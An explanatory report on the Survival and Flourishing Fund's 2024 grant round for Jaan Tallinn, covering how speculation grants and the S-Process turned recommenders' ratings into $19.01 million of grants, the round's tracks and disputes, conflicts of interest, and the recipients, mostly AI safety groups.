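# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round and Zvi Mowshowitz's Big Nonprofits Post

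## The fund, its donor and how organisations entered the 2024 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a website that organises grant applications and their evaluation for donors who care about "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". In the second half of 2024 it ran a round for one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, judged the applications. Their evaluations led to recommended grants totalling $19.01 million for 80 recipients, mostly for work on AI safety and policy. One of the twelve, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, then drew on the applications to write The Big Nonprofits Post, a long public guide for other donors.

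SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. BERI's money had come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. He also helped design the S-Process (for "Simulation Process"), which computes grants from the recommenders' ratings. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and finds people to judge them, and the donor decides what to give. It does keep a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which some of the grants pass. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the software and runs operations under its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie.

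SFF's rounds grew quickly. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF's running log of its rounds, the first distributed $2.01 million at the end of 2019. Two rounds in 2021 distributed a little under $10 million each, and two in 2023 distributed about $21 million each. The main round of 2026 came to $63.64 million, with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a second donor.

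Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype. He has firm views about existential risk but lets a dozen other people judge the applications. SFC's 2024 advertisement for a software engineer gives the aim as making it easier for philanthropists to delegate their deliberations to trusted advisors. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, described the problem in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund. A rich person who starts a foundation, he said, has to hire someone and trust that person with most of a fortune, in a field where results are much harder to judge than market returns. The S-Process requires less trust because Tallinn publishes his priorities, helps pick the recommenders, and sees their work before deciding how much money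 each of them directs.

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, largely about AI, and works with Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit. The 2024 round was his second as a recommender, after one in 2021, and SFF named him again in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

### Three forms and a first grant

SFF set out the rules in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024). Applicants had until 1 July 2024, an extended deadline, to submit three forms. The first was the Long-Form Application. The second, the Rolling Application, required a link to the finished long form and had one version for charities and another for companies seeking money without giving up equity. After submitting it, applicants received an email with an application ID. They needed that ID and links to both earlier forms to submit the third form, a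 request for a speculation grant.

A speculation grant is a quick grant made before the round's funding decisions. A separate group of people, whom SFF calls speculators, each have a budget for these grants and can approve one within a week of a request. Requesting one was optional in earlier rounds, but in 2024 SFF discarded any application that came without a request. Only a grant approved by 17 July guaranteed the applicant a place in the round. A grant approved after that date secured a place in the following round instead.

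SFF's announcement gives no minimum size for a speculation grant. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, puts it at $10,000, and the results support this. Of the 71 recipients with a speculation grant on record, 21 had exactly $10,000 and none had less. A $10,000 grant does little for an organisation that needs emergency cash. It looks much more like the least a speculator could give to get an application in front of the recommenders, so by 2024 the grants were serving both purposes.

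Any money speculators have already given an organisation is deducted from the amount the round later recommends. If speculators gave Y dollars and the round recommends Z, Tallinn pays a further Z − Y, or nothing if Y is larger. The organisation keeps the early grant in either case.

The speculators' own budgets also depend on the round. SFF works through the arithmetic in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* with an invented speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 of it for a "Beta Institute". (The budget is an entry in SFF's spreadsheet; no money ever reaches Alice.) After the round, SFF runs its simulation again to price that grant from the recommenders' ratings. The scale sets the most valuable dollar in the round at $1, so the $50,000 can be worth at most $50,000. Say it comes out at $33,000. Tallinn picks a total sum for refilling all the speculators' budgets,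 and SFF shares it out in proportion to value:

*refill = value of the grant × (Tallinn's total ÷ combined value of all the speculation grants)*

If Tallinn's total is three times the combined value, Alice's refill is 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget ends at $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. At that rate, her refill would have exceeded the $50,000 she granted if the grant's value had been above roughly $16,700. When Tallinn's total exceeds what the speculators spent, the programme grows. By February 2025 it had about 40 speculators with about $20 million between them, up from $4 million at the start.

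This gives speculators a reason to predict what the recommenders will like. They can still back an organisation they expect the round to undervalue, but their budget shrinks if it does. Speculators therefore tend to admit organisations that suit the recommenders' tastes, which is fine if those tastes are good but a drawback if the round is meant to find what the recommenders miss.

Mowshowitz thought that requiring applicants to have a grant from one of a few dozen speculators had "greatly raised the average quality" of applications. He was a speculator himself and so saw applications on both sides of this filter, but his view is one insider's impression, and SFF has published no ratings of the applications that were filtered out. He also attributes the improvement to far more organisations applying than in 2021 and to nearly all of them wanting to expand. Well over 100 applications still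 got through. He read most of them once and followed a selection of links, then moved on unless something stood out quickly. He was most confident when he could verify an accomplishment himself or when someone he trusted vouched for the project, and he admits that this favoured insiders. The speculator requirement probably favoured them too, since an unknown applicant now had to win over two sets of busy people.

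### Main, Freedom and Fairness

The other change in 2024 was that SFF split its recommenders into three panels, or tracks, each with its own budget. SFF estimated $3 million to $10 million for the Main Track, which had six recommenders and worked as earlier rounds had. It estimated $1 million to $3 million each for the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, which had three recommenders apiece. Applicants could flag their application for either of these two tracks, but all three panels could fund any eligible application.

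SFF considered a society fair when morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their own goals, alone or in groups, without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. Its objectives for freedom called for work on free speech, on privacy, property and association, and on the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that different places can try different rules for technology. Its objectives for fairness were to give the global majority more say over AI, resist monopoly in AI development, prevent conflict and abuse arising from discrimination, and widen representation in AI governance.

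SFF's organisers set up separate panels for a political reason. They argued that in the current climate the left or the right becomes the main champion of certain values, and that a panel seeking bipartisan consensus will then under-represent those values even where everyone would benefit. Giving each value its own judges and money avoids the need for consensus. SFF added that neither track was for promoting left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

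In the Freedom Track, Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two other recommenders, which made it hard to divide up the reading. When he asked at the first session how much weight to give freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case on freedom. It was also hard to say what counted as promoting it, since a light regulation passed now might prevent a heavy-handed one later, and freedom for bad actors today can lead to everyone else losing theirs. Mowshowitz ranked the explicitly freedom-focused applications substantially higher and otherwise funded what seemed best. SFF has kept both tracks. It repeated its reasoning almost word for word in *Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, updated in March 2026, and raised the estimate for each to between $2 million and $4 million.

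Six of the twelve recommenders agreed to let SFF publish their names in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024):

- **Main Track:** Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*; Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, head of the forecasting site Metaculus.
- **Freedom Track:** Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson.
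- **Fairness Track:** Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face.

The other six recommenders stayed anonymous: three on the Main Track, one on Freedom and two on Fairness. Four of the six named recommenders (Turan, Watson, Mowshowitz and Solaiman) also appear on SFF's February 2025 list of speculators. When SFF calculates the value of a speculator's grants, it excludes any ratings that speculator entered as a recommender.

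The Fairness Track also made the most use of an exception to the entry rule. Recommenders could consider applications that had no speculation grant, and they could invite organisations to apply. Nine of the 80 recipients have no speculation grant on record. Eight of those nine received money from the Fairness Track, and together they accounted for more than four-fifths of the money it recommended. Such cases were rare overall. In its rules for the next-but-one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) said that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. The Fairness Track may have funded so many applicants without one because its recommenders had recruited them, or because the speculators did not know that part of the field or think highly of it.

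### Complaints, and SFF's answers

Applicants have mostly complained about the paperwork. Chen, who has applied to SFF and sponsored other applicants, called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen. Habryka objected to having to enter answers in several places, where one omission can lose an applicant the grant, and to a speculation form on which applicants must explain why the money is urgent, even though everyone has to file it. Chen credited SFF with giving unrestricted grants and with paying out speculation grants fairly quickly.

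A Main Track recommender from the 2026 round made similar points in the forum post *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), adding that the long forms waste applicants' time and discourage promising projects from applying. SFC replied in the comments that the speculation request is now part of the main application form and that applicants may leave the question about urgency blank. It also defended some of the form's length, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications to compete with the careful ones. One commenter, used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, found SFF's form much easier. The merged form solves part of the 2024 problem, but a request that everyone files automatically is poorly suited to identifying who needs money quickly.

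The more serious dispute is over who may receive speculation grants. In the conversation with Chen, Habryka said that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations during the 2026 round. By his account, about 25 groups had expected the money and were relying on it because the round takes months. He guessed that $5 million to $6 million was held up, within a range of $3 million to $10 million. Habryka knows the speculation scheme well because he co-designed it with Critch, but he also has a stake in the dispute. He said the block finally pushed him to start a competing system, Lightcone Commons. It has since completed its first round, and Mowshowitz made it a focus of his advice to donors that December in *Giving Tuesday* (2026).

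*SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), a page last updated in September, gives SFC's side, but mentions neither advocacy groups nor a block. The company holds itself responsible for the effects of grants it helps to make, so it reserves the right to refuse one. It is most likely to refuse a grant when it believes the risks outweigh the benefits. Where people disagree about that balance, SFC wants the opinion of organisations active in the same area. In 2026 it invited a group of them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and answer positive, negative or abstain, with comments. Four have agreed to be named publicly: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Five more take part anonymously.

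The answers do not bind SFC. It usually shares the totals with speculators and recommenders, but keeps each organisation's response confidential so that members can speak freely. SFC admits that it first described the panel to speculators and recommenders as able to approve or veto grants. Ashkie has taken responsibility for that mistake, which SFC attributes to internal confusion about the panel's role. SFC also expects to refuse more AI-related grants if the coming years become more chaotic, and fewer if they become calmer.

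The two accounts are compatible. To a speculator, a company that reviewed some 30 contested grants one by one would look much like a company that had frozen a category. The 2026 results suggest that the freeze, whatever its exact scope, did not become a ban on advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists about $1.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

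## How recommenders' ratings became grant amounts

Applications that had won a speculation grant went to all twelve recommenders, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2024 rules required each recommender to skim every one. Recommenders then investigated as they saw fit, phoning applicants or asking people who knew the work. The recommenders in each track met with a few of the organisers three or four times, for three hours each time. They could change their ratings until the end of the last meeting, when SFF locked them.

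A rating was a marginal value curve, showing how much a recommender thought each additional dollar to an organisation was worth, given what it had already received in the round. The curves sloped downwards because an organisation might need its first dollars to keep a project running but spend its last on a nicer office.

Tallinn then rated the recommenders in much the same way. For each one, he drew a curve showing how much he valued letting that person direct another dollar, and these curves determined the recommenders' budgets. The software allocated the money $1,000 at a time, with the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, the money went to the organisation where that recommender most valued another dollar, taking into account what the other recommenders had already given. This continued until the budgets ran out, and Tallinn could still adjust the final amounts.

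SFF does not publish how much money each recommender directed. Dividing each track's total by its number of recommenders gives an average of about $2 million on the Main Track, $1.1 million on the Freedom Track and $750,000 on the Fairness Track. The split within a track can be uneven. Mowshowitz reported that in the 2021 round, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

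### Why Tallinn moves last

Recommenders do not know their budgets while they are rating, so they have to rank organisations well past the point where they expect their money to run out. Habryka explained to Chen that this lets a donor, once all the ratings are in, send an imaginary $1 million or $3 million through any mix of recommenders and see which grants would follow. This is the simulation in "Simulation Process". A donor who planned to give $2 million but finds the reasoning poor can give $200,000 instead, or nothing.

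Habryka also wants the donor to go last as a check on gaming. Suppose recommenders A and B both think organisation X deserves the next grant, and A knows that B thinks so. A can mark X down, leave B to pay for it, and spend the money saved on an organisation that A likes and B doesn't. A donor who reads the reasoning behind the ratings might notice this and can send less money through A. Mowshowitz described the same temptation after the 2021 round, when recommenders could see late in the process how much money each change would move, though he thought everyone had resisted it.

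Gaming can be hard to identify, though. In 2024 Mowshowitz strongly marked down talent funnels, meaning programmes that recruit or train people for a field, both because he thought the field was short of money and time and because he expected other recommenders to rate these programmes highly. He said so openly, and leaving some applications to colleagues who like them is a sensible way to divide the work. But it can produce the same curve as free-riding, so Tallinn would have to know a recommender's reasons to tell the two apart.

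In 2024 Tallinn used his final adjustments to give more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had estimated that the round would total $5 million to $15 million, but it ended at $19.01 million. SFF also lets donors make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. Its results list only the final amounts, so outsiders cannot see which ones Tallinn adjusted.

### One champion is enough

In this invented example of turn-taking, recommenders A and B have $200,000 each, A goes first, and the money moves in steps of $100,000. The table shows the value each recommender puts on an organisation's first, second and third $100,000, and the average of the two.

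| Organisation | A's values | B's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 9, 7, 1 | 9.5, 6.5, 1.5 |
| Y | 7, 5, 1 | 6, 5, 0 | 6.5, 5, 0.5 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 1 | 4, 1.5, 0.5 |

1. A funds X, whose first step A values at 10.
2. X's next step is now its second, which B values at 7. B values Z's first step at 8, so B funds Z.
3. A values X's second step at 6 and Y's first at 7, so A funds Y.
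4. B values X's second step at 7, Y's second at 5 and Z's second at 3, so B funds X.

X gets $200,000, and Y and Z get $100,000 each. Z is funded even though A thinks it is worthless, because B put it first.

If the same $400,000 is instead allocated by average rating, it funds the four steps with the highest averages: X's first (9.5), X's second and Y's first (6.5 each), and Y's second (5). X and Y get $200,000 each and Z gets nothing. The funded steps are worth 28 by A's ratings, up from 23 under turn-taking, and 27 by B's, down from 30. Averaging gives a slightly higher combined score, but turn-taking is better for B, the only one who believes in Z.

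SFF chose turn-taking deliberately. It says it designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund. In its general FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) calls this hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Projects that might succeed on that scale tend to divide opinion, so averaging recommenders' ratings would often screen them out. Mowshowitz still thought recommenders took too few risks in 2024. Organisations have to justify themselves every time they return for money, and a huge success earns them little extra. He wrote that rewarding big successes afterwards might help, but few donors have shown much enthusiasm for doing so on the scale required.

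The drawback of needing only one champion is that nobody can block a grant. A recommender's zero might mean that an organisation is useless or that it is dangerous, and turn-taking treats the two alike. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to everyone, for organisations they thought harmful. In 2024 recommenders could publicly disown a grant, which SFF marked with an asterisk in the results. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 despite having two asterisks.

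### What the average adds

For the 2024 round, SFF created a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' curves. SFF used these averaged curves to allocate $1.69 million, about 9 percent of the total.

In the example, A and B both give Y's second step a respectable value of 5, but both run out of money before they reach it. If a synthetic mean recommender then has $100,000 to spend, the money goes to Y. The synthetic mean recommender therefore helps organisations that many recommenders like but none ranks first. Three of the 2024 recipients (The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab) received money from it and none from any track.

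Averaging, unlike turn-taking, is affected by the scale each recommender uses. If B multiplies every rating by ten, the result under turn-taking stays the same, because the software only compares B's numbers with each other. In the average, B's ratings now outweigh A's. Z's first step comes out at 40, ahead of Y's first step at 33.5, and the $400,000 goes exactly where it went under turn-taking. Equal weighting therefore gives recommenders equal influence only if they all rate on the same scale, and SFF did not explain in its announcement how it matched the scales.

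The average also gives a hasty rating as much weight as a careful one, which matters a lot when recommenders are short of time.

### Too much to read

The 2024 recommenders were very short of time. Mowshowitz had to assess more than twice as many applications as in 2021 in roughly the same number of hours. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with each of the organisations he investigated most closely, and rarely much longer than that on each one outside the call and the group discussions. He compared the work to blitz chess. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to a limited extent.

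Mowshowitz also had less reason to look hard at borderline cases than in 2021. Money was plentiful then. No recommender would have spent the whole round's budget alone, and an organisation mostly had to persuade someone that it was better than nothing. In 2024 he knew that he could not fund even all the applications he found outstanding. He put most of the others in the middle of his ranking, but still rated them as well as he could because every rating fed into the synthetic mean recommender.

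Habryka thinks the workload is partly SFF's own fault. He told Chen that it made no sense to want every recommender to read every application. He said someone who knows nothing about defence against biological weapons should be able to skip those applications and concentrate on a field they understand. Chen agreed.

SFF's rule is milder than Habryka describes. In 2024, SFF asked recommenders to skim applications and told them a complete evaluation was unnecessary because their time is limited. It kept the same wording for 2026. Still, skimming 100 applications at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours, longer than all the meetings put together. Habryka's proposal would save most of that time, which recommenders could spend on the applications they are best placed to judge.

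Averaging would work poorly, however, if recommenders specialised. In the worked example, A's zero halves Z's score from 8 to 4, whether A studied Z and found it worthless or barely read its application. SFF would need to exclude recommenders who had not looked at an application from its average.

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz had proposed a different remedy: hiring people to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started. They would put the key facts into a consistent form, answer the recommenders' questions and check their notes for mistakes. He worried that this might skew the ratings towards whatever the assistants could easily evaluate, but expected the extra depth to be worth it. He doesn't mention any such staff in his account of 2024.

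The shortage of time also adds to insiders' advantage. Mowshowitz tried to correct for this advantage, doubted that he had corrected enough, and did not know how to fix it under this structure. He told outsiders to keep applying anyway, since the possible grants are so large compared with the effort. Another reason to try again, according to SFF's FAQ, is that each round brings in new recommenders with different views. The FAQ also says that SFF gives no feedback to applicants it does not recommend. That is understandable with so many applications, but it hurts outsiders most, because someone with friends in the field can ask them what went wrong.

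The separate tracks made the shortage of time worse, because what someone on the Main Track learned from a good phone call might never reach the three people on the Freedom Track. SFF does let recommenders talk as much as they like outside the formal process. The synthetic mean recommender also combines ratings from all three tracks, but only after the discussions are over, too late for anyone to learn from the comparison.

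### Asking for too much

After 2021 Mowshowitz published a list of things that would help an applicant get money, whether or not he approved of them. Asking for a lot was near the top, partly because of the shape of the curves that showed how much each additional dollar to an organisation was worth. Recommenders at that time set three numbers for each organisation: the value of its first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how far the line between those two points should bend. The line was straight by default.

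Suppose a recommender values an organisation's first dollar at 10, and the recommender's budget runs out when the best remaining option is worth 5. With a straight line, the organisation receives

*grant = useful amount × (1 − 5 ÷ 10)*

or half of whatever the recommender accepts as the useful amount. An organisation that makes a case for $100,000 gets $50,000. If the same organisation, with the same first project, makes a case for $500,000, it gets $250,000. Modest applicants had trouble getting even the small sum they asked for, because the value of their money fell so steeply. A recommender could compensate by bending the line or by overstating the useful amount, but Mowshowitz did not think people had compensated fully.

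In 2024 many applicants asked for far more than they had ever spent. Some may have been following advice to do so, although nearly all of them also wanted to grow. By then SFF had changed the software so that recommenders could build a curve out of several straight segments. A recommender could hold the value at 10 for the first $100,000 and drop it almost to zero after that. The organisation would then get $100,000 whether it asked for $100,000 or $500,000.

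Mowshowitz went through the applications once just to check whether each request was reasonable for the organisation's size, and he tried to reward modest requests. He looked at whether applicants wanted full or partial funding, for how long, and how fast they planned to grow. For well-known organisations that could raise large sums elsewhere, such as METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, he put a high value on a small grant as a sign of endorsement and a much lower value on anything larger.

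The new curves removed the automatic advantage of a big request, but recommenders still had to decide where each curve should drop, and the amount the applicant requested is an obvious starting point. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for somewhat more still helped on average, though less than it used to. He also knew of at least one recommender with whom it had backfired.

### Recommenders with ties to applicants

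In a field this small, some recommenders will have connections to applicants. Under the S-Process, recommenders declare possible conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether they must step aside. As Mowshowitz described the rule in 2021, a recused recommender could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. The group recused him from two applicants that year, including Lightcone, which he believed he would otherwise have funded. An applicant can still receive money after a recusal if another recommender supports it.

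Two of the 2024 grants went to organisations with ties to members of the Freedom Track. Balsa Policy Institute, the charity behind Mowshowitz's Balsa Research, received $33,000. Psychosecurity Ethics, a project of the European Responsible Artificial Intelligence Office (EURAIO), received $38,000. EURAIO's president is Nell Watson, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Nell (Eleanor) Watson*. SFF's entry for the grant does not name the project's head, who may or may not be Watson.

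Both grants came entirely from the Freedom Track, with nothing from the other two tracks or the synthetic mean recommender. Thirteen other organisations were in the same position. Together the two grants make up about 2 percent of the total recommended in that track.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports its results by track without listing recusals, and Mowshowitz's essay on the round mentions none. If the 2021 rule still applied, Mowshowitz could not have directed money to Balsa, and Watson, if recused, could not have directed any to the EURAIO project. Other members of the panel would have directed that money. Nothing in the published record suggests that either of them broke a rule.

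SFF allows recommenders to publish their own ratings as long as they protect the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it. That is difficult on a panel of three with one anonymous member. If Mowshowitz and Watson both published their ratings, a reader could use subtraction to work out much of what the third person had funded, and SFF asks people not to do that.

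## Who received the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published the results of the 2024 round as a table of the 80 recipients. It lists the amounts each got from the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks and from the synthetic mean recommender, followed by the total. The Oxford China Policy Lab, for example, got $81,000 from the Main Track, $109,000 from the Fairness Track and $29,000 from the synthetic mean recommender, a total of $219,000. The $10,000 in parentheses beside that total is the lab's speculation grant. This early grant counts towards the total, so Tallinn still owed the lab $209,000.

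The table also names a receiving charity, which is often separate from the project being funded. Many small projects are not legal entities and take donations through another organisation. For example, the AI Futures Project's grant went to a Czech association called Epistea. Every grant in the round was for general support, so the funded projects could decide how to spend it.

SFF recommended $19.01 million in grants but expected Tallinn to pay $19.86 million. The difference of $0.85 million comes from seven organisations that had already received more in speculation grants than the round then recommended. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, a philosophy lab at the Australian National University, accounts for more than half of it. The round recommended $32,000 for the lab, but speculators had already given it $480,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute accounts for another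 $207,000, with $53,000 recommended and $260,000 granted. The other five exceeded their recommendations by $13,000 to $65,000 each. SFF's full list of grants shows the larger speculation grant, not the recommended amount, for all seven.

Both totals are well above SFF's estimate of $5 million to $15 million. According to SFF's log, the two rounds of 2021 stayed within their estimates, but every general round from the second half of 2022 onwards exceeded theirs. The first round of 2023 distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million.

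### The largest recommendations

The ten largest recommendations add up to $7.77 million, or 41 percent of the total.

| Recipient | Recommended | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | Lobbies on AI policy in the United States |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | Does safety research and supports other researchers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | Advises the British government on extreme risks, including AI and biology |
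| MATS Research | $639,000 | Pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | Tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and shows policymakers the results |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | Runs meetings on AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists |
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | Builds AI tools for public consultation and group decisions |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $530,000 | Regrants money to small AI safety projects |
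| Longview Philanthropy | $522,000 | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| Tarbell Fellowship | $520,000 | Trains journalists to cover AI |

The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and the two together received about 15 percent of the round. Speculators had already given $1.12 million of the Action Fund's money, leaving Tallinn $501,000 to pay. The table also includes $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants to others. SFF's results do not show where that money went next.

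The cut-off at ten is arbitrary. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, came eleventh with $518,000, just $2,000 less than the tenth recipient. Lightcone Infrastructure followed with $513,500 and the AI Futures Project with $505,000. Most recipients got far less, with a median recommendation of about $144,000. The smallest recommendation was $5,000, for the British legal campaign group Foxglove.

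### How much was for AI

Only eight recipients plainly work on something other than AI. They received about $927,000, or 5 percent of the total. Half of that was for protection against engineered or natural pandemics: $254,000 for SecureBio, $128,000 for SecureDNA and $78,000 for Blueprint Biosecurity. The other five were:

- the MSEP Project, which develops software for designing molecular machines ($166,000);
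- the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules ($119,000);
- the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters ($113,000);
- *Palladium*, a magazine about governance ($42,000);
- History Lab, a Columbia University project on government records ($27,000).

Even this group is not entirely clean, since SecureBio also studies how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

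At least fifteen other recipients, which received about $3.7 million in total, combine AI with other work. The largest are the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Longview, Lightcone and Global Shield, which presses governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophes and received $424,000. SFF does not break these grants down by cause, so AI's share of the round must be between about three-quarters, if none of them count as AI work, and about 95 percent, if all of them do.

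According to the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of the 2025 money went to AI, 7 percent to biosecurity, and the rest to causes including fertility, longevity and mathematics. Biosecurity's share in 2024 was 2.4 percent, counting only the three specialist groups.

### What the tracks paid for

The Main Track directed more than three times as much money as the Freedom Track, its nearest rival.

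| Source | Estimate | Recommended | Recipients | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | 46 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $1,508,000 |
| Freedom Track | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | 43 | Global Shield, $353,000 |
| Fairness Track | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | 14 | AI Objectives Institute, $419,000 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | None given | $1.69 million | 43 | AI Objectives Institute, $119,000 |

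Many recipients appear in more than one row, so the counts add up to more than 80.

The Freedom Track supported almost as many organisations as the Main Track with less than a third of the money, giving an average of about $76,000 each. Its two largest amounts, for Global Shield and the AI Futures Project, made up more than a fifth of its total. The Fairness Track gave twice as much per recipient and favoured university researchers. It provided $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab and $163,000 for a machine learning lab at the University of Rhode Island.

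Twenty-one organisations received money from both the Main and Freedom Tracks. Only three received money from both Freedom and Fairness: FAR AI, which does technical safety research, the Tarbell Fellowship and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Together they received $57,000 from those two tracks, and all three received far more from the Main Track. This is some evidence that the Freedom and Fairness panels had different preferences, though turn-taking exaggerates the difference, since recommenders have less reason to add money to an organisation that a colleague has already funded.

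SFF's results list no speculation grant for eight organisations backed by the Fairness Track and do not explain why. The blanks could be omissions from the table. None of the eight appears in the 2025 results.

### The one disowned grant

The Charter Cities Institute, marked with two asterisks, was the only recipient whose grant any recommender publicly disowned. SFF did not publish the objectors' names or reasons.

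The $119,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track. A city that sets many of its own rules fits that track's focus on self-governing territories. A public objection suggests stronger disapproval than a low rating would. A recommender could have thought the institute a poor use of the round's money because it does not work on AI, without thinking it harmful.

Such objections remained rare in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund marked two of that year's recommendations. It put two asterisks on $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, and one on $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology.

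### Gaps left by a larger donor

Benjamin Todd, one of the Main Track recommenders, wrote afterwards that the round had shown him unusually good opportunities for other donors. The main reason was a change at Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It had stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
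- the rationality community, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI);
- outreach to high school students;
- questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as whether digital minds can suffer.

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures was not funding or not fully funding. Think tanks outside the United States sometimes avoid American money because they don't want to appear to speak for a foreign donor. Foundations cannot pay for political campaigns. Other groups had fallen below Good Ventures' standard, though Todd thought Good Ventures might be wrong about some of them.

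Todd guessed that organisations in these gaps had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. An organisation facing a bar twice as high has to look twice as valuable per dollar to get a grant, so a donor who funds the best of those turned away should get more for the money.

He did not publish a calculation behind the estimate, and SFF has not released the ratings needed to check it, but the results fit his account. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund were receiving nothing from Good Ventures, according to Todd, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is British. Together, these three organizations received a fifth of the recommended money.

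Todd also named groups where he thought more money would help. SecureBio had received about $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had a budget in the millions but got only $251,000 from the round. METR had enough money for the near future, but its computing costs were growing very quickly.

### What another $10 million would have bought

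SFF published its own guide to these gaps. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), it simulated adding $5 million and $10 million to the round. It shared the extra money among the recommenders in proportion to Tallinn's trust in them and let their existing ratings determine the grants. The largest additions in the $10 million simulation were these:

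| Recipient | With $5 million more | With $10 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $280,000 | $550,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $190,000 | $450,000 |
| MATS Research | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Palisade Research | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $180,000 | $370,000 |

All six had already received money in the round, and most of the first $5 million would have gone to organisations that had also received some. The simulation is therefore more useful to a donor for topping up existing grants than for finding organisations the recommenders had passed over.

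The list is also incomplete, because SFF included an addition only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10 percent of the organisation's original request. The listed amounts come to about $2.9 million in the smaller simulation and $8.1 million in the larger one. The rest presumably went out in sums too small to list.

Todd thought the list was a useful source of ideas but not very reliable, because recommenders had put less thought into ratings at that level. His own suggestions differ from it in places. SecureBio and its sister project SecureDNA got nothing extra in the $5 million simulation and $210,000 between them in the larger one. Lightcone, which Todd said faced a major shortfall, does not appear in either. Of the two guides available to donors, one gives a single recommender's considered opinion and the other is based on hurried ratings by twelve.

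### Tallinn's other grants that year

The 2024 round was only about half of what Tallinn gave through SFF's processes that year. SFF also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without taking applications. The committee's 28 grants listed for 2024 total $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Lightcone received $1.72 million for its general work, and the Center for AI Safety, its Action Fund and the foundation behind the messaging app Signal each received $1 million in general support. The committee also gave Mowshowitz an unconditional gift of $200,000, which is relevant to his advice on where to donate.

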